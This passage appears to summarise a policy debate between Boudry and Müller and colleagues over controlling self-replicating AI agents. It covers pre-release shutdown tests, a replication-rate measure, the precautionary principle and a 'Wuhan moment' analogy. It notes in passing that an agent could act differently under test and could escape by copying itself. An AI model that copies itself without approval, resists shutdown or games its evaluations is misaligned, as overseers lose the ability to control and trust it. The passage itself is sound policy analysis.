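Developers of high-impact agents would also keep records of each system's ancestry. Before release, they would have to show that an agent could not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, that it passed shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions, and that people could revoke each variant.

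These rules are specific enough for an inspector to check, but the five properties have no numerical thresholds. An ordinary office agent that saves notes, rewrites its instructions, starts helper agents and uses a browser could have most of these properties while its owner still decided which versions to keep. A useful measure would be the average number of lasting copies each copy makes without a person's approval. If that number is above one, the population grows on its own. But a test would have to include computers the agent was not supposed to reach, and an agent that behaved differently under test could still score zero.

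More broadly, Boudry objects to the case for acting early. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since the possible harms include the collapse of human society, they would prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that this ignores the benefits people lose when they restrict a technology. He blames such caution for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power could have prevented, and for blindness that vitamin-enriched rice could have prevented. The Rio principle partly meets his objection because it covers only cost-effective measures, but planning for the worst case goes further and could justify almost any restriction.

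They also argue over the original article's question of whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", a comparison with COVID-19. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI's reproduction from the start. Müller and colleagues answered that they had meant that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all the routes, and expects the routes to uncontrolled AI to be equally hard to foresee.

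The disagreement over policy is smaller than this suggests. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but thinks someone will probably release one eventually, by accident or out of malice. He would then rely on obedient AI systems to find and remove the escaped ones. That could work only if the obedient systems removed every variant faster than it could copy itself.
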